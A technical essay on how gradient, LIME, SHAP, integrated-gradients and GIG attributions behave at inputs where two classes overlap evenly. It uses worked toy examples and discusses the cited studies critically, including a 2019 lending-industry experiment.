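SmoothGrad makes several noisy copies of an input, computes the gradient at each and averages the results. Baehrens and colleagues had proposed a similar average over a box around the input to dampen the effect of outliers in the training data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to remove visual noise from the gradient maps of image classifiers. They changed an image by an amount too small to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. Mucsányi and colleagues note that averaging makes the attributions slightly less local.

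How much less depends on the noise width. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. In the one-feature example, where the range is 0 to 3, that would be a width of 0.3 to 0.6. The averaged posterior would then have a slope between 0.33 and 0.48, so noise at the usual setting would already make the flat overlap look like a crossing. They had no ground truth and judged the maps by eye, but a clearer picture of an object doesn't show that the gradient describes the network's behaviour at that image. *SAM* (2020) found that changing the noise width from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 altered SmoothGrad maps considerably for ordinary networks, and much less for networks trained to be robust to small perturbations.

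Averaging the function's gradients can also give a different result from taking the gradient of its average. The exact posterior in the example has zero slope except at its jumps, which a noisy copy of the input hits with probability zero, so SmoothGrad returns zero at every noise width. For a continuous fitted function, the two results agree in theory, but a finite sample may miss the steep parts. Suppose the model replaces each jump with a ramp that is 0.02 wide and has a slope of 25. With σ = 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies land on a ramp. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, SmoothGrad would return exactly zero in 38% of runs on this example and at least 0.5 in the rest, with a mean of 0.48 across all runs.

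LIME reaches a similar result without derivatives. It perturbs the input, records the model's output for each perturbed version, weights the versions by their closeness to the input, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. In a simplified setting, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) showed that these coefficients are approximately proportional to the model's partial derivatives. If the perturbed inputs are evenly spread and the weights are Gaussian with width σ, the fitted slope at 1.5 exactly equals the slope of the averaged posterior, which is 0.48 at σ = 0.5. The kernel width therefore has the same effect as the noise in SmoothGrad. *OptiLIME* (2020) found in a small example that widening the kernel makes the coefficients more stable across repeated runs but worsens the linear model's fit.

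The standard version of LIME for tables first divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that this version gives all inputs in the same bins the same explanation, up to sampling noise. In the example, the bin edges fall at 1, 1.5 and 2. The posterior averages one half both in the bin that contains 1.5 and over the other three bins together, so LIME's coefficient is zero at every width. Two versions of LIME therefore give 0.48 and 0 for the same input and posterior.

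A LIME coefficient of zero doesn't prove that the model is flat around the input. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, obtained coefficients of zero on a wine dataset at a kernel width of 0.1. At that width, a perturbed input that differs in even one bin has a weight of e^(−50), so the standard implementation's penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data. Garreau and von Luxburg found that a coefficient can change sign as the width varies, and they recommend large widths to avoid such effects. With a large width, however, LIME describes the model over a wide region around an ambiguous input rather than at the input itself.

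### Noise at full brightness

In the flat overlap, the posterior's gradient is exactly zero, but a trained model's gradient almost never is. Part of the difference comes from the model's smoothness, which spreads the posterior's jumps at the edges of the overlap over a distance nobody chose. Part of that rise can reach the middle. Logistic regression is the extreme case, with a probability slope of about 0.7 at 1.5. The part of the gradient that comes from smoothness consistently points toward class 1.

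There is no real slope in the overlap, so any slope in the fitted function there is noise. As the previous section showed, that slope can be considerable even where the function is close to one half. Strong smoothing may make it tiny, but its direction still depends on which labels the training sample happened to contain and on the random starting point of the training. Noise alone therefore determines which feature gets the largest share. At a crossing, which has a real slope, noise of the same size would barely change the direction.

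The length of the gradient would distinguish a crossing from a flat overlap, but most displays remove it. Suppose a model's gradient is (0.50, −0.25) at a crossing and (0.002, −0.001) in a flat overlap, which is 250 times shorter. Dividing each gradient by its own largest absolute value turns both into (1, −0.5), so a heatmap shows them in identical colors.

This practice is still standard. To compare attribution methods on image networks, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) takes absolute values and scales every heatmap to the range from 0 to 1. The rescaling makes sense for comparing where methods place their scores, since the methods use different units, but it hides the fact that a method found almost nothing. *A matter of attitude* (2023) describes how scaling signed values this way also makes gradients of zero appear at medium brightness, so they look moderately important.

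*Visual-TCAV* (2024) measured how misleading this can be for concept maps, which show where a network detects a given concept. It compared 200 images that contained a small tag with 200 that didn't. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum substantially raised the activation on images without the tag. Using limits estimated from a set of examples avoided much of this increase. Concept maps differ from plain gradients, but scaling either by its own range always produces a bright spot.

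*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends scaling all explanations in a set by the 99th percentile of their combined values, so that a few outliers don't determine the brightness. On this scale, a flat overlap would look dark if the model is smooth there. With probability gradients, inputs that the model classifies with near certainty would also look dark, so the viewer needs the predicted probability to tell the two apart.

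### Flatness that comes from the network

Even a gradient of exactly zero at a predicted probability of one half doesn't prove that the data overlap there. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give the example

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2).

At (0, 0) the sum inside is −2, so both the output and the gradient are zero. At (2.1, 0) the output is 0.1, so x₁ does affect the function. Pramanik and colleagues use the example to argue that a zero gradient doesn't make a feature unimportant. It also shows how a network can make an overlap look flat when it isn't. If f were a classifier's log-odds, the predicted probability would be exactly one half, with a gradient of zero, wherever x₁ + x₂ is less than 2. But the true log-odds might be x₁ + x₂ − 2 throughout.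 Then the posterior at (0, 0) would be 0.12, so the label wouldn't be evenly balanced there.

Their attribution method for language models, HETA, adds second derivatives to detect influence that the gradient misses. This helps at an isolated point of zero slope, like the centre of the middle cluster in Baehrens and colleagues' example, but inside the flat region of a ReLU the second derivatives are zero too. HETA also masks parts of the input and measures how the output changes. Only a finite change like this can reach beyond the flat region, and, as with a wide window, the user has to choose how far to go. The nearest point where f begins to rise is 1.4 units from (0, 0), and whether that is a small step depends on the scale of the features.

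Smooth units have a milder form of the problem. The softplus function, log(1 + e^z), has a slope of 0.000045 at z = −10, so a network may look flat without being exactly flat. Converting log-odds to probabilities adds another kind of saturation. A network that has memorised its training labels may output 0.98 for an input whose posterior is one half. For the same log-odds gradient, the factor p(1 − p) then shrinks the probability gradient to 8% of what it would be at an output of one half. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) reports that, in tests of Grad-CAM on a standard image network, a photograph of guitar picks had a predicted probability of 100% and a heatmap too faint to see.

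In such cases, labelled inputs from the region around (0, 0) can show whether the flatness comes from the data or the network. A hundred are easily enough to distinguish a posterior of 0.12 from one half. Computing more gradients won't help, because they all describe the fitted function.

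## What do Shapley values and integrated gradients report there, and which answer is right?

Unlike gradients, Shapley values and integrated gradients compare the input with others further away, so they can give non-zero scores even in the middle of a flat overlap. The two running examples are simple enough to calculate these scores exactly. Unless stated otherwise, the function to explain is the true posterior for class 1, which a perfectly trained model would output.

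### Shapley values in the corner bars

The point (0.5, 0.5) is the centre of the square where the two bars overlap. With two features, the Shapley formula needs four values: the expected output when we know neither feature, only the first, only the second, and both. The expected output is 0.5 when we know neither feature, because the classes are equally frequent, and also when we know both, because the posterior in the overlap is 0.5.

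In conditional SHAP, the value for x₁ alone is the average posterior over all inputs with x₁ = 0.5. This equals the posterior we would have if nobody had recorded x₂. All class 0 inputs have x₁ between 0 and 1, so their density along that feature is 1, while class 1 inputs spread from 0 to 4 with a density of 1/4. Therefore

v({1}) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2.

For x₂ the classes swap roles, so v({2}) = 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives

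φ₁ = ½(0.2 − 0.5) + ½(0.5 − 0.8) = −0.3,

φ₂ = ½(0.8 − 0.5) + ½(0.5 − 0.2) = +0.3.

Learning x₁ lowers the probability of class 1 by 0.3 in either order, from 0.5 to 0.2 if x₁ comes first and from 0.8 to 0.5 if it comes second.

Interventional SHAP draws the unknown x₂ from the whole population instead, where it exceeds 1 with probability 3/8. With x₁ = 0.5, the posterior is then 0, and otherwise it is one half. So

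v({1}) = 5/8 · 1/2 + 3/8 · 0 = 0.3125,

v({2}) = 5/8 · 1/2 + 3/8 · 1 = 0.6875,

and the scores are −0.1875 and +0.1875. They are smaller because fewer of the filled-in values lead out of the overlap. Among inputs that really have x₁ = 0.5, 60% have x₂ above 1, compared with 37.5% in the population.

Extrapolation does not cause this difference. As Günther and colleagues note, the only model outputs that affect an input's SHAP scores are the average output and the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with the input. For (0.5, 0.5), every point that SHAP uses lies in one of the bars. But at the unambiguous input (2, 0.5), interventional SHAP also depends on the model's output in the empty region around (2, 3). If that output is 0, x₁ gets a score of 0.22 and x₂ gets 0.28. If it is 1, the scores are 0.41 and 0.09, which reverses the features' ranking.

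A trained model may not output exactly one half at the ambiguous point. With two features, the gap between the scores is φ₂ − φ₁ = v({2}) − v({1}), which doesn't contain the output at that point. Suppose a random forest has memorised a training point at (0.5, 0.5) with label 1 and outputs 0.82 there, while its averages over other inputs are correct. The conditional scores become −0.14 and +0.46. Both rise by 0.16, but they are still 0.6 apart.

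The exact posterior gives no finite scores on the log-odds scale, because its log-odds are infinite outside the overlap. A trained classifier might output +4 where only class 1 occurs, −4 where only class 0 occurs and zero in the overlap. Conditional SHAP would be (−2.4, +2.4) and interventional SHAP (−1.5, +1.5). A classifier with outputs of ±8 would double these scores, although its probabilities would change only from 0.98 to 0.9997 and from 0.02 to 0.0003. So the size of the log-odds scores at an ambiguous input depends on how extreme the classifier's outputs are at unambiguous inputs.

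### Conflicting evidence and absent evidence

In the offset squares, the centre of the overlap is (1.5, 1.5). Both classes have a density of 1/2 at x₁ = 1.5, so knowing x₁ alone leaves the posterior at 1/2, and the same is true of x₂. Interventional SHAP gives the same values. If we fix x₁ at 1.5 and draw x₂ from the population, the posterior is 1 in a quarter of cases, 1/2 in half and 0 in a quarter, which averages to 1/2. Every term in the Shapley formula is therefore zero.

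| | Corner bars at (0.5, 0.5) | Offset squares at (1.5, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Posterior given x₁ alone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Posterior given x₂ alone | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Conditional SHAP | (−0.3, +0.3) | (0, 0) |
| Interventional SHAP | (−0.1875, +0.1875) | (0, 0) |

Within each class the two features are independent, so we can multiply the odds that each contributes. In the corner bars, x₁ favors class 0 by 4 to 1 and x₂ favors class 1 by 4 to 1, which leaves even odds. In the offset squares, each feature contributes even odds. The evidence therefore conflicts in the corner bars and is absent in the offset squares. The Shapley values reflect this difference, but the probability and the gradient do not.

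Research on active learning, where a model selects the inputs people should label next, uses a related distinction. *Multifaceted Uncertainty Estimation for Label-Efficient Deep Learning* divides the entropy of a prediction into "vacuity", which comes from a lack of evidence, and "dissonance", which comes from strong but conflicting evidence. Both are based on the total evidence for each class, whereas Shapley values can show which features support opposing classes. We also know the posterior in the offset squares exactly, so evidence is absent there because the features favor neither class, not because data is scarce.

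Interventional SHAP can also give different attributions at two points where the log-odds and their gradient are the same. Suppose class 1 is Gaussian with centre (1, 1), class 0 is Gaussian with centre (−1, −1), and both have variance 1 in each feature. The log-odds are 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is zero at both (0, 0) and (1, −1), and the gradient is (2, 2) at both points. Interventional SHAP, computed on the log-odds, gives (0, 0) at the first point and (2, −2) at the second, where x₁ supports class 1 and x₂ supports class 0 equally strongly.

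Shapley values of zero do not prove that evidence is absent, however. When both the output and the average output are one half, the formula for two features reduces to φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v({2})], so the scores vanish whenever the two features alone point equally far in the same direction. Take 100 inputs with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 | 10 |
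| yes | no | 20 | 0 |
| no | yes | 20 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 40 |

An input with two yeses has a 0.5 probability of being class 1. Learning the first yes raises the probability from 0.5 to 30/40 = 0.75, and learning the second lowers it back to 0.5. Each feature therefore contributes +0.25 when we learn it first and −0.25 when we learn it second, so both conditional Shapley scores, which average over the two orders, are zero.

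Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use such a cancellation to argue against SHAP. Their model has two binary features and outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 if x₂ = 1 and −1/2 if x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the output, but the SHAP score of x₁ is 1/8 − 1/8 = 0, while x₂, which makes no difference once x₁ is 1, gets 0.25. A user can detect such cases by looking at the expected outputs (0.75 and 0.75 in the table above) before averaging combines them into scores.

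### Integrated gradients and the baseline

IG cannot be applied directly to the exact posterior, because the posterior has jumps. Boosted trees have the same problem, and *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) extends IG to such models. For the running examples, it is enough to replace each jump with a steep ramp and then narrow it.

If the baseline is (2.5, 0.5), where only class 1 occurs, the path to (0.5, 0.5) runs along the horizontal bar. Since x₂ never changes, its score is zero. x₁ changes by −2, and the posterior drops from 1 to 0.5. If that drop happens over a ramp 0.02 wide, the ramp has a slope of 25 and takes up 1% of the path, so the average slope is 0.25 and the score for x₁ is −2 × 0.25 = −0.5. A ramp half as wide would be twice as steep, so the score would be the same.

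| Baseline | Classes present there | IG at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.5) | class 1 only | (−0.5, 0) |
| (0.5, 2.5) | class 0 only | (0, +0.5) |
| (0.2, 0.7) | both | (0, 0) |

The first two rows average to (−0.25, +0.25), which resembles the Shapley values. But each row by itself correctly describes how the input differs from that row's baseline.

In practice, integrated gradients are approximated by adding up the gradients at small intervals along the path, as *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) describes. This sum can miss a steep ramp, just as SmoothGrad can. With 50 evenly spaced points on the path from (2.5, 0.5), x₁ gets 0 if no point lands on the ramp and −1 if one does. Both errors are detectable because completeness requires the scores to sum to −0.5.

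Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a baseline with a score near zero. For the same input and model, this advice produces different answers for the two classes. To explain the probability of class 1, the baseline would be a point where only class 0 occurs, and x₂ would get all the credit. To explain the probability of class 0, it would be a point where only class 1 occurs, and x₁ would get all the credit.

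Common default baselines are not neutral either. In the corner bars, the baseline (0, 0) lies at a corner of the overlap, so both scores are zero. In the offset squares, only class 1 occurs at (0, 0), and the scores at (1.5, 1.5) are −0.25 each. This difference depends on where zero falls on each measurement scale. Sarpong and Commey say the zero baseline is often pathological for images, because black pixels are part of the picture.

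The average input is another popular baseline. In the offset squares it is (1.5, 1.5), which is also the point being explained, so every score is automatically zero. In the corner bars it is (1.25, 1.25), where neither class has any inputs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns of this problem in weather and climate models, where the mean state of a system may never occur.

The point (2.5, 2.5) also lies outside the data. On the way from there to (0.5, 0.5), the first three quarters of the path cross the empty region, and the path enters the overlap exactly at its corner, (1, 1). The result depends on the model's output in the empty region, which the data don't determine. The table shows three models that all reproduce the posterior exactly wherever there are data. (The ramps have the same shape for both features.)

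| Output in the empty region | Change from baseline to input | IG at (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | (−0.75, +0.25) |
| 0 | +0.5 | (−0.25, +0.75) |
| 0.5 | 0 | (−0.5, +0.5) |

The first two models are ordinary decision trees. One splits first on whether x₁ exceeds 1 and outputs 1 if it does, and the other splits first on whether x₂ exceeds 1 and outputs 0 if it does. No test on real inputs could distinguish them, yet their attributions rank the two features differently. Using the average input as the baseline gives the same three results, because the path from that baseline also passes through (1, 1).

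### Many baselines, or a neutral one

Averaging over several baselines makes the result depend less on any single one. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of IG, reviews this approach. One version, Expected Gradients, usually takes a random sample of the data as baselines. In the corner bars, 3/8 of the inputs are in the part of the horizontal bar where only class 1 occurs, and as baselines they give (−0.5, 0). Another 3/8 are in the corresponding part of the vertical bar and give (0, +0.5), and the remaining quarter are in the overlap and give (0, 0). The average is (−0.1875, +0.1875), which exactly matches the interventional SHAP scores. The two methods agree because both average over comparisons with members of the population, and on each of these paths only one feature changes the output. Every path stays inside a bar, so the result doesn't rely on extrapolation.

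The choice of baseline matters in practice too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with a standard network and scored the attributions with DiffID, which is based on how the output changes when one inserts or deletes the highest-rated pixels. IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. This kind of test can show which baseline is better at finding pixels that affect the output, but not which comparison a user wanted.

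Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue for a neutral baseline, which should be the closest point to the input that lies within the data and where the model outputs one half. Their search algorithm starts at the input and moves toward random examples of the class that the model currently considers less likely, taking smaller steps as the output approaches one half. On synthetic data, a baseline inside the data produced only positive scores, while one outside produced mixed signs. They want a score's sign to show whether increasing a feature pushes the input toward a class, for instance when looking for evidence of disease in brain scans.

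Near a straight boundary, however, the closest neutral baseline makes all scores positive, because the line from that baseline to the input runs parallel to the gradient and each feature's change therefore has the same sign as its slope. In the example of the two Gaussians, the input (1, −0.5) has log-odds of 1. The closest neutral point is (0.75, −0.75), which gives both features a score of 0.5. From (0, 0), which is also neutral and within the data, the scores are 2 and −1. Only the scores from (0, 0) show that x₂ favors class 0.

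The rule fails for ambiguous inputs. If the model's output is already one half, the closest neutral point is the input itself, so every score is zero. This happens in the corner bars, in the offset squares and at any crossing. *FRInGe* chooses its reference from predicted distributions instead of inputs. That doesn't help if the reference is an even split, because the model already predicts an even split for an ambiguous input.

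### What completeness leaves open

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so satisfying it doesn't show that the individual scores are right. At (0.5, 0.5), the output equals the population average, so the SHAP scores must sum to zero. The pairs (−0.3, +0.3) and (0, 0) both do, as would (−100, +100).

A small change in the baseline can abruptly change how integrated gradients splits the same total between the features. Suppose the point to explain in the offset squares is (1.5, 1.5) and the baseline is (0.5, 0.5), where only class 1 occurs. The posterior drops to one half only when both features have passed 1. From this baseline they pass it at the same moment, so each gets −0.25. If the baseline is (0.4, 0.5), x₁ passes 1 last and gets the whole −0.5. If it is (0.5, 0.4), x₂ does.

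Merrill and colleagues list the usual further axioms: when models are added, their scores should add too, a feature that never matters should get zero, and features that play the same role should get the same score. Together with completeness, these determine the Shapley values once we have chosen what the model outputs for every incomplete set of features, but they don't settle that choice. Merrill and colleagues show that we could assign zero to every incomplete set and still satisfy all the axioms. Each of N features would then get f(x)/N, so at an ambiguous input with two features and f(x) = 0.5, each would get 0.25, whatever the data look like.

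So the axioms cannot tell us which of the results in this section is correct. That depends on what the user wants to know.

### Should every score be zero?

There is a good argument for reporting zeros. At (0.5, 0.5), one can raise either feature by almost 0.5 without making either class more likely. Someone who sees a score of −0.3 for x₁ might wrongly think that a slightly larger x₁ would make class 1 more likely. The output also equals the average output, so there is no deviation to explain.

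The objection is that a feature the model never uses also gets a score of zero, and here the model uses both features. Raising x₁ to 1.5, for example, would make class 1 certain. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, where dropping any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. Létoffé and colleagues extend this definition to numerical outputs by ignoring changes smaller than a chosen tolerance.

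With a tolerance below 0.5, fixing one feature in the corner bars doesn't guarantee an output of about one half, because the other feature could exceed 1. Fixing both does guarantee it, so both are relevant. The same is true at (1.5, 1.5) in the offset squares. Huang and Marques-Silva hold that a relevant feature should never get a score of zero. By that standard, giving both features zero would be wrong in both examples, and SHAP would be wrong in the offset squares.

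We can also compute Shapley values based on relevance, by assigning the value 1 to any set of features that guarantees the output and 0 to any other set. Both features then get 1/2 in both examples. These scores correctly reflect that the output depends on both features, but they are the same whether the evidence conflicts or is absent.

Zeros are the right answer if the question is whether a small change in the feature would shift the prediction toward one class. A technician can use them to rule out a slight measurement error as the cause of the ambiguity, as long as the error is smaller than the distance to the edge of the overlap.

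### Should the scores oppose each other?

The best argument for scores like −0.3 and +0.3 is that each feature is informative by itself. Someone who knew only x₁ = 0.5 should bet on class 0 at 4 to 1, and someone who knew only x₂ = 0.5 should bet on class 1 at the same odds. If the features were medical tests, a doctor would have reason to repeat them if two strong results contradicted each other, but to order a different test if both results were inconclusive.

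One objection is that the classifier always has both features, so what either would indicate without the other is irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a function of three binary features that returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. For the input (1, 0, 1) it returns 0, and x₃ plays no role because x₁ = 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value of x₃ is still 1/8, because x₃ = 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 3/4 when x₁ and x₂ are unknown.

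Whether that score is a mistake depends on whether evidence should still count after another feature has made it redundant. It shouldn't for someone who wants to know what the output depends on. The objection is weaker in the corner bars, because neither feature makes the other redundant. With x₁ fixed at 0.5, x₂ still determines whether the probability of class 1 is one half or zero.

A more serious objection is that the size of the scores depends on distant inputs. If the bars have length L instead of 4, the posterior in the overlap is still one half, but the conditional scores become ∓½(L − 1)/(L + 1). Their magnitude grows from about 0.02 at L = 1.1 to 0.41 at L = 10, while that of the interventional scores grows from 0.02 to 0.225. *The Explanation Game* (2025) objects to SHAP because it averages over the whole feature space, so regions of no interest for a prediction can push its scores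 to almost any value. In the corner bars, though, the distant inputs make x₁ = 0.5 evidence for class 0, since such a value becomes rarer in class 1 as the bars get longer.

Opposing scores therefore show what each feature suggests on its own and whether the features agree. The probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 show this more directly. They don't depend on the order in which we learn the features, and they also reveal the evidence in the example with 100 inputs, where the Shapley values are zero. With many features, we would also have to look at combinations, whose number grows quickly.

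### Should the scores refer to a stated comparison?

Any score other than a plain gradient already involves a comparison, so one may as well state the comparison. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* lists clarity about the question being asked as a possible advantage of an explicit baseline. Merrill and colleagues wanted to explain differences between two inputs because American lenders have to give reasons for each decision a model makes, and an applicant may want to know why a seemingly similar application got a different score. They note that, for a smooth model and two given inputs, IG is the only path-based method that satisfies their axioms.

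The drawback is that the choice of baseline determines the answer. At (0.5, 0.5), one can blame x₁ alone, credit x₂ alone or report that neither feature matters, and each result is correct for some baseline inside the data. A lender who wanted to avoid mentioning a feature could look for a baseline that gives that feature a score of zero.

Attribution against a stated comparison explains why one input is less clear than another. An ambiguous input can be compared with a clear member of each class. For the corner bars, the attributions are (−0.5, 0) compared with a clear member of class 1 and (0, +0.5) compared with a clear member of class 0. The input isn't clearly class 1 because x₁ is too small, and it isn't clearly class 0 because x₂ is too small. Anyone can check this by raising one feature at a time and observing the output.

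Of the answers considered here, this pair of attributions best explains why the classifier is undecided, as long as the two are not averaged. In the offset squares, the baseline (0.5, 0.5) gives (−0.25, −0.25) and the baseline (2.5, 2.5) gives (+0.25, +0.25). Together they show that both features are too large for a clear member of class 1 and too small for a clear member of class 0. Their average, (0, 0), loses this information. In the corner bars, every baseline where only class 1 occurs gives (−0.5, 0), however long the bars are. The offset squares need several baselines for each class because the split between the features changes with the baseline.

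## What did the test on two overlapping ovals show?

Only one published experiment appears to target a flat overlap directly. Merrill and colleagues ran it in 2019 to test Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG), their extension of IG to models with jumps. They drew points uniformly from two overlapping ovals, one higher than the other, and trained a classifier to tell which oval each point came from. They designed the task so that both ovals were equally likely in the overlap, which meant no classifier could do better than chance there. They used XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, with 50 trees of depth 6.

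The classifier's output was near zero in the overlap, which means even odds on the log-odds scale. Merrill and colleagues then explained its outputs with GIG and with TreeExplainer, which calculates SHAP scores for tree models. They report that GIG's credits clustered near −0.5 for points only in the lower oval, near 0 for points in the overlap and near 0.5 for points only in the upper oval. TreeExplainer's credits followed this pattern less closely. The researchers concluded that GIG captures "the structure of the underlying scoring manifold in ways that SHAP does not".

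The evidence for this is a pair of plots. The caption cites Spearman coefficients, which measure how well two rankings agree, but the text gives no values and doesn't say which rankings they compare. It also omits the baselines, the variant of SHAP, the number of points and the scale of the output that the two methods explained.

These gaps matter more because the authors had a commercial interest in the result. All five worked at ZestFinance (later Zest AI), which sold software for building lending models, and their paper cites two of their own patent applications. The last author, Douglas Merrill, was the company's chief executive. He told a US House committee in written testimony that lenders used the software to approve more loans and reduce defaults (Merrill, 2019). A few months later, the company's chief technology officer promoted GIG to banks in *Introducing Generalized Integrated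 Gradients (GIG)* (Budzik, 2020).

### How GIG divides the credit

Like IG, GIG follows the straight line from a baseline to the input. It collects every threshold in the model's trees and finds the points where the line crosses one. Between crossings the model is smooth, and GIG uses ordinary integrated gradients. At each crossing, GIG compares the model's output just before and just after, and credits the whole jump to the feature whose threshold the line crossed. Each feature's total credit is the sum of its credits from the smooth stretches and the jumps. XGBoost's output is constant between thresholds, so in the ovals test all the credit came from jumps.

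Sometimes the line crosses the thresholds of several features at the same point. With k features, 2ᵏ boxes meet there, and the model may have a different output in each. GIG then applies the Shapley formula to these outputs, averaging over the orders in which the features could cross their thresholds.

The example model outputs 0 if x₁ is below 1. If x₁ is at least 1, it outputs 2 when x₂ is below 1 and 5 otherwise. The table compares GIG with baseline Shapley, the version of interventional SHAP that fills in unknown features from a single baseline, here (0, 0).

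| Input | What happens along the line | GIG | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | x₁ crosses first (0 to 2), then x₂ (2 to 5) | (2, 3) | (3.5, 1.5) |
| (2, 3) | x₂ crosses first (no change), then x₁ (0 to 5) | (5, 0) | (3.5, 1.5) |
| (2, 2) | both cross together (0 to 5) | (3.5, 1.5) | (3.5, 1.5) |

The model outputs 5 for all three inputs, and Shapley credits the features in the same way each time. The credit GIG gives each feature depends on which threshold the line reaches first.

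*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes both methods as sums along paths. GIG follows one straight line, while baseline Shapley averages over all paths that change one feature at a time. The paper proves that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of functions of single features and products of pairs of features. The model in the table doesn't have this form, because x₂ matters only once x₁ has passed its threshold.

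They also note that a nonlinear change of scale leaves interventional Shapley values unchanged but can change the credits computed along a straight line. In the first row, suppose the records contained the square of x₂ instead of x₂. The threshold would still be 1, but x₂ would cross it a quarter of the way along the line instead of halfway, before x₁ crosses at one third. The credits would change from (2, 3) to (5, 0), although the model would make the same predictions.

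### Is GIG free of arbitrary choices?

Merrill and colleagues ask what GIG contributes if it only combines integrated gradients with Shapley weights at the jumps, and their first answer is speed. The time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features, and lending models often have hundreds or thousands. GIG needs the Shapley formula only for the features that cross together, and in their studies at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature. This speed is an advantage over the general formula, but less of one over TreeExplainer, which they call very fast.

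They also answer that GIG is objective because, unlike Shapley values, it needs no rule for filling in unknown features. They prove that only one set of credits satisfies their axioms for a given model and pair of inputs.

Those axioms include completeness and the other usual ones from the previous section, plus four more. Strong symmetry requires that swapping two features in a continuous model swaps their credits. A feature with the same value at both inputs must get zero credit, and exchanging the two inputs must reverse the sign of every credit. The fourth, insensitivity to remote change, requires the credits to depend only on the model's outputs in an arbitrarily narrow tube around the line.

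The last axiom rules out baseline Shapley. To explain the input (3, 2) in the table, baseline Shapley needs the model's outputs at (3, 0) and (0, 2), both of which are off the line. So the proof doesn't give someone who cares about those outputs a reason to prefer GIG. The user must still choose the baseline, and the straight line is also a choice. Ward and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on the original paper, wrote a year later that such uniqueness claims are irrelevant for most applications and called the usual choice of path arbitrary.

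*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls GIG "not particularly novel" because it just uses baseline Shapley at the jumps. The paper found only moderate differences between IG and baseline Shapley in limited simulations, and it recommends baseline Shapley because it also works for trees. The criticism is fair for a single jump, but over a whole line GIG and baseline Shapley can disagree considerably, as the first two rows of the table show.

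### Where the three groups could come from

On the probability scale, a perfect model of the ovals outputs 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three regions. If the average output at the baselines is 1/2, the credits of the two features must sum to −0.5, 0 and 0.5 by completeness, and these are the reported values. SHAP, or any other complete method, would give the same sums with the same output and baselines. The caption could mean that the three groups are these sums or that they are the credits of a single feature. If they are the sums, they are just the model's output minus 1/2, but if they are one feature's credits, GIG must have given that feature nearly all the credit.

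The scale is also unclear. An output near zero in the overlap suggests log-odds, since the probability there would be near 0.5. But credits of ±0.5 are small for log-odds. With a common learning rate of 0.1, fifty trees would push the log-odds beyond 5 in a large region that contains only one class. If GIG explained probabilities while TreeExplainer explained log-odds, that alone would make the two plots differ.

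The choice of baseline could also explain the group at zero. The overlap of two ovals is convex, so a straight line between any two points in it stays inside. If the baseline were in the overlap and the model were perfect, GIG would therefore give zero to both features at every other point there, without detecting anything about the shape of the ovals.

GIG usually averages over many baselines, and then the credits are no longer guaranteed to be zero, as the corner bars showed. If the baselines came from only one class, the sum of the credits would change too. In the offset squares, the average posterior among members of class 0 is 1/8, so the credits at an ambiguous point would sum to 3/8. Budzik describes a one-sided comparison like this for lending, where GIG compares each denied applicant with each approved one and averages the results, but an input that belongs equally to both groups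 has no obvious opposite group to be compared with.

Ward and colleagues also mention the ovals, but as an example of the methods agreeing. They write that averaging over many baselines often seems to bring path methods close to Shapley values. This is hard to reconcile with the contrast the original paper draws from the same experiment.

### Why SHAP scores may rightly spread out

Even if the plots were directly comparable, a tight group at zero wouldn't prove that GIG gave the better answer. Suppose the ovals were two discs of radius 1, the upper centred at (0, 0.5) and the lower at (0, −0.5), and the quantity to explain were the probability that a point comes from the upper disc. The horizontal coordinate x₁ has the same distribution in both discs, so on its own it leaves that probability at one half. The height x₂ is informative. At a height of 0.3, the upper disc is 1.96 wide and the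 lower disc 1.2, so a point at that height comes from the upper disc with probability 1.96/3.16 = 0.62.

The point (0, 0.3) lies in both discs, so its posterior is one half. Conditional SHAP gives x₁ a score of −0.06 and x₂ a score of +0.06. At (0, 0.45), where the lower disc is much narrower, the scores are −0.13 and +0.13. Both scores are zero at (0, 0), and their signs reverse below that point. The scores therefore form a continuous band instead of a single cluster, even though the model is perfect and the posterior is one half throughout the overlap.

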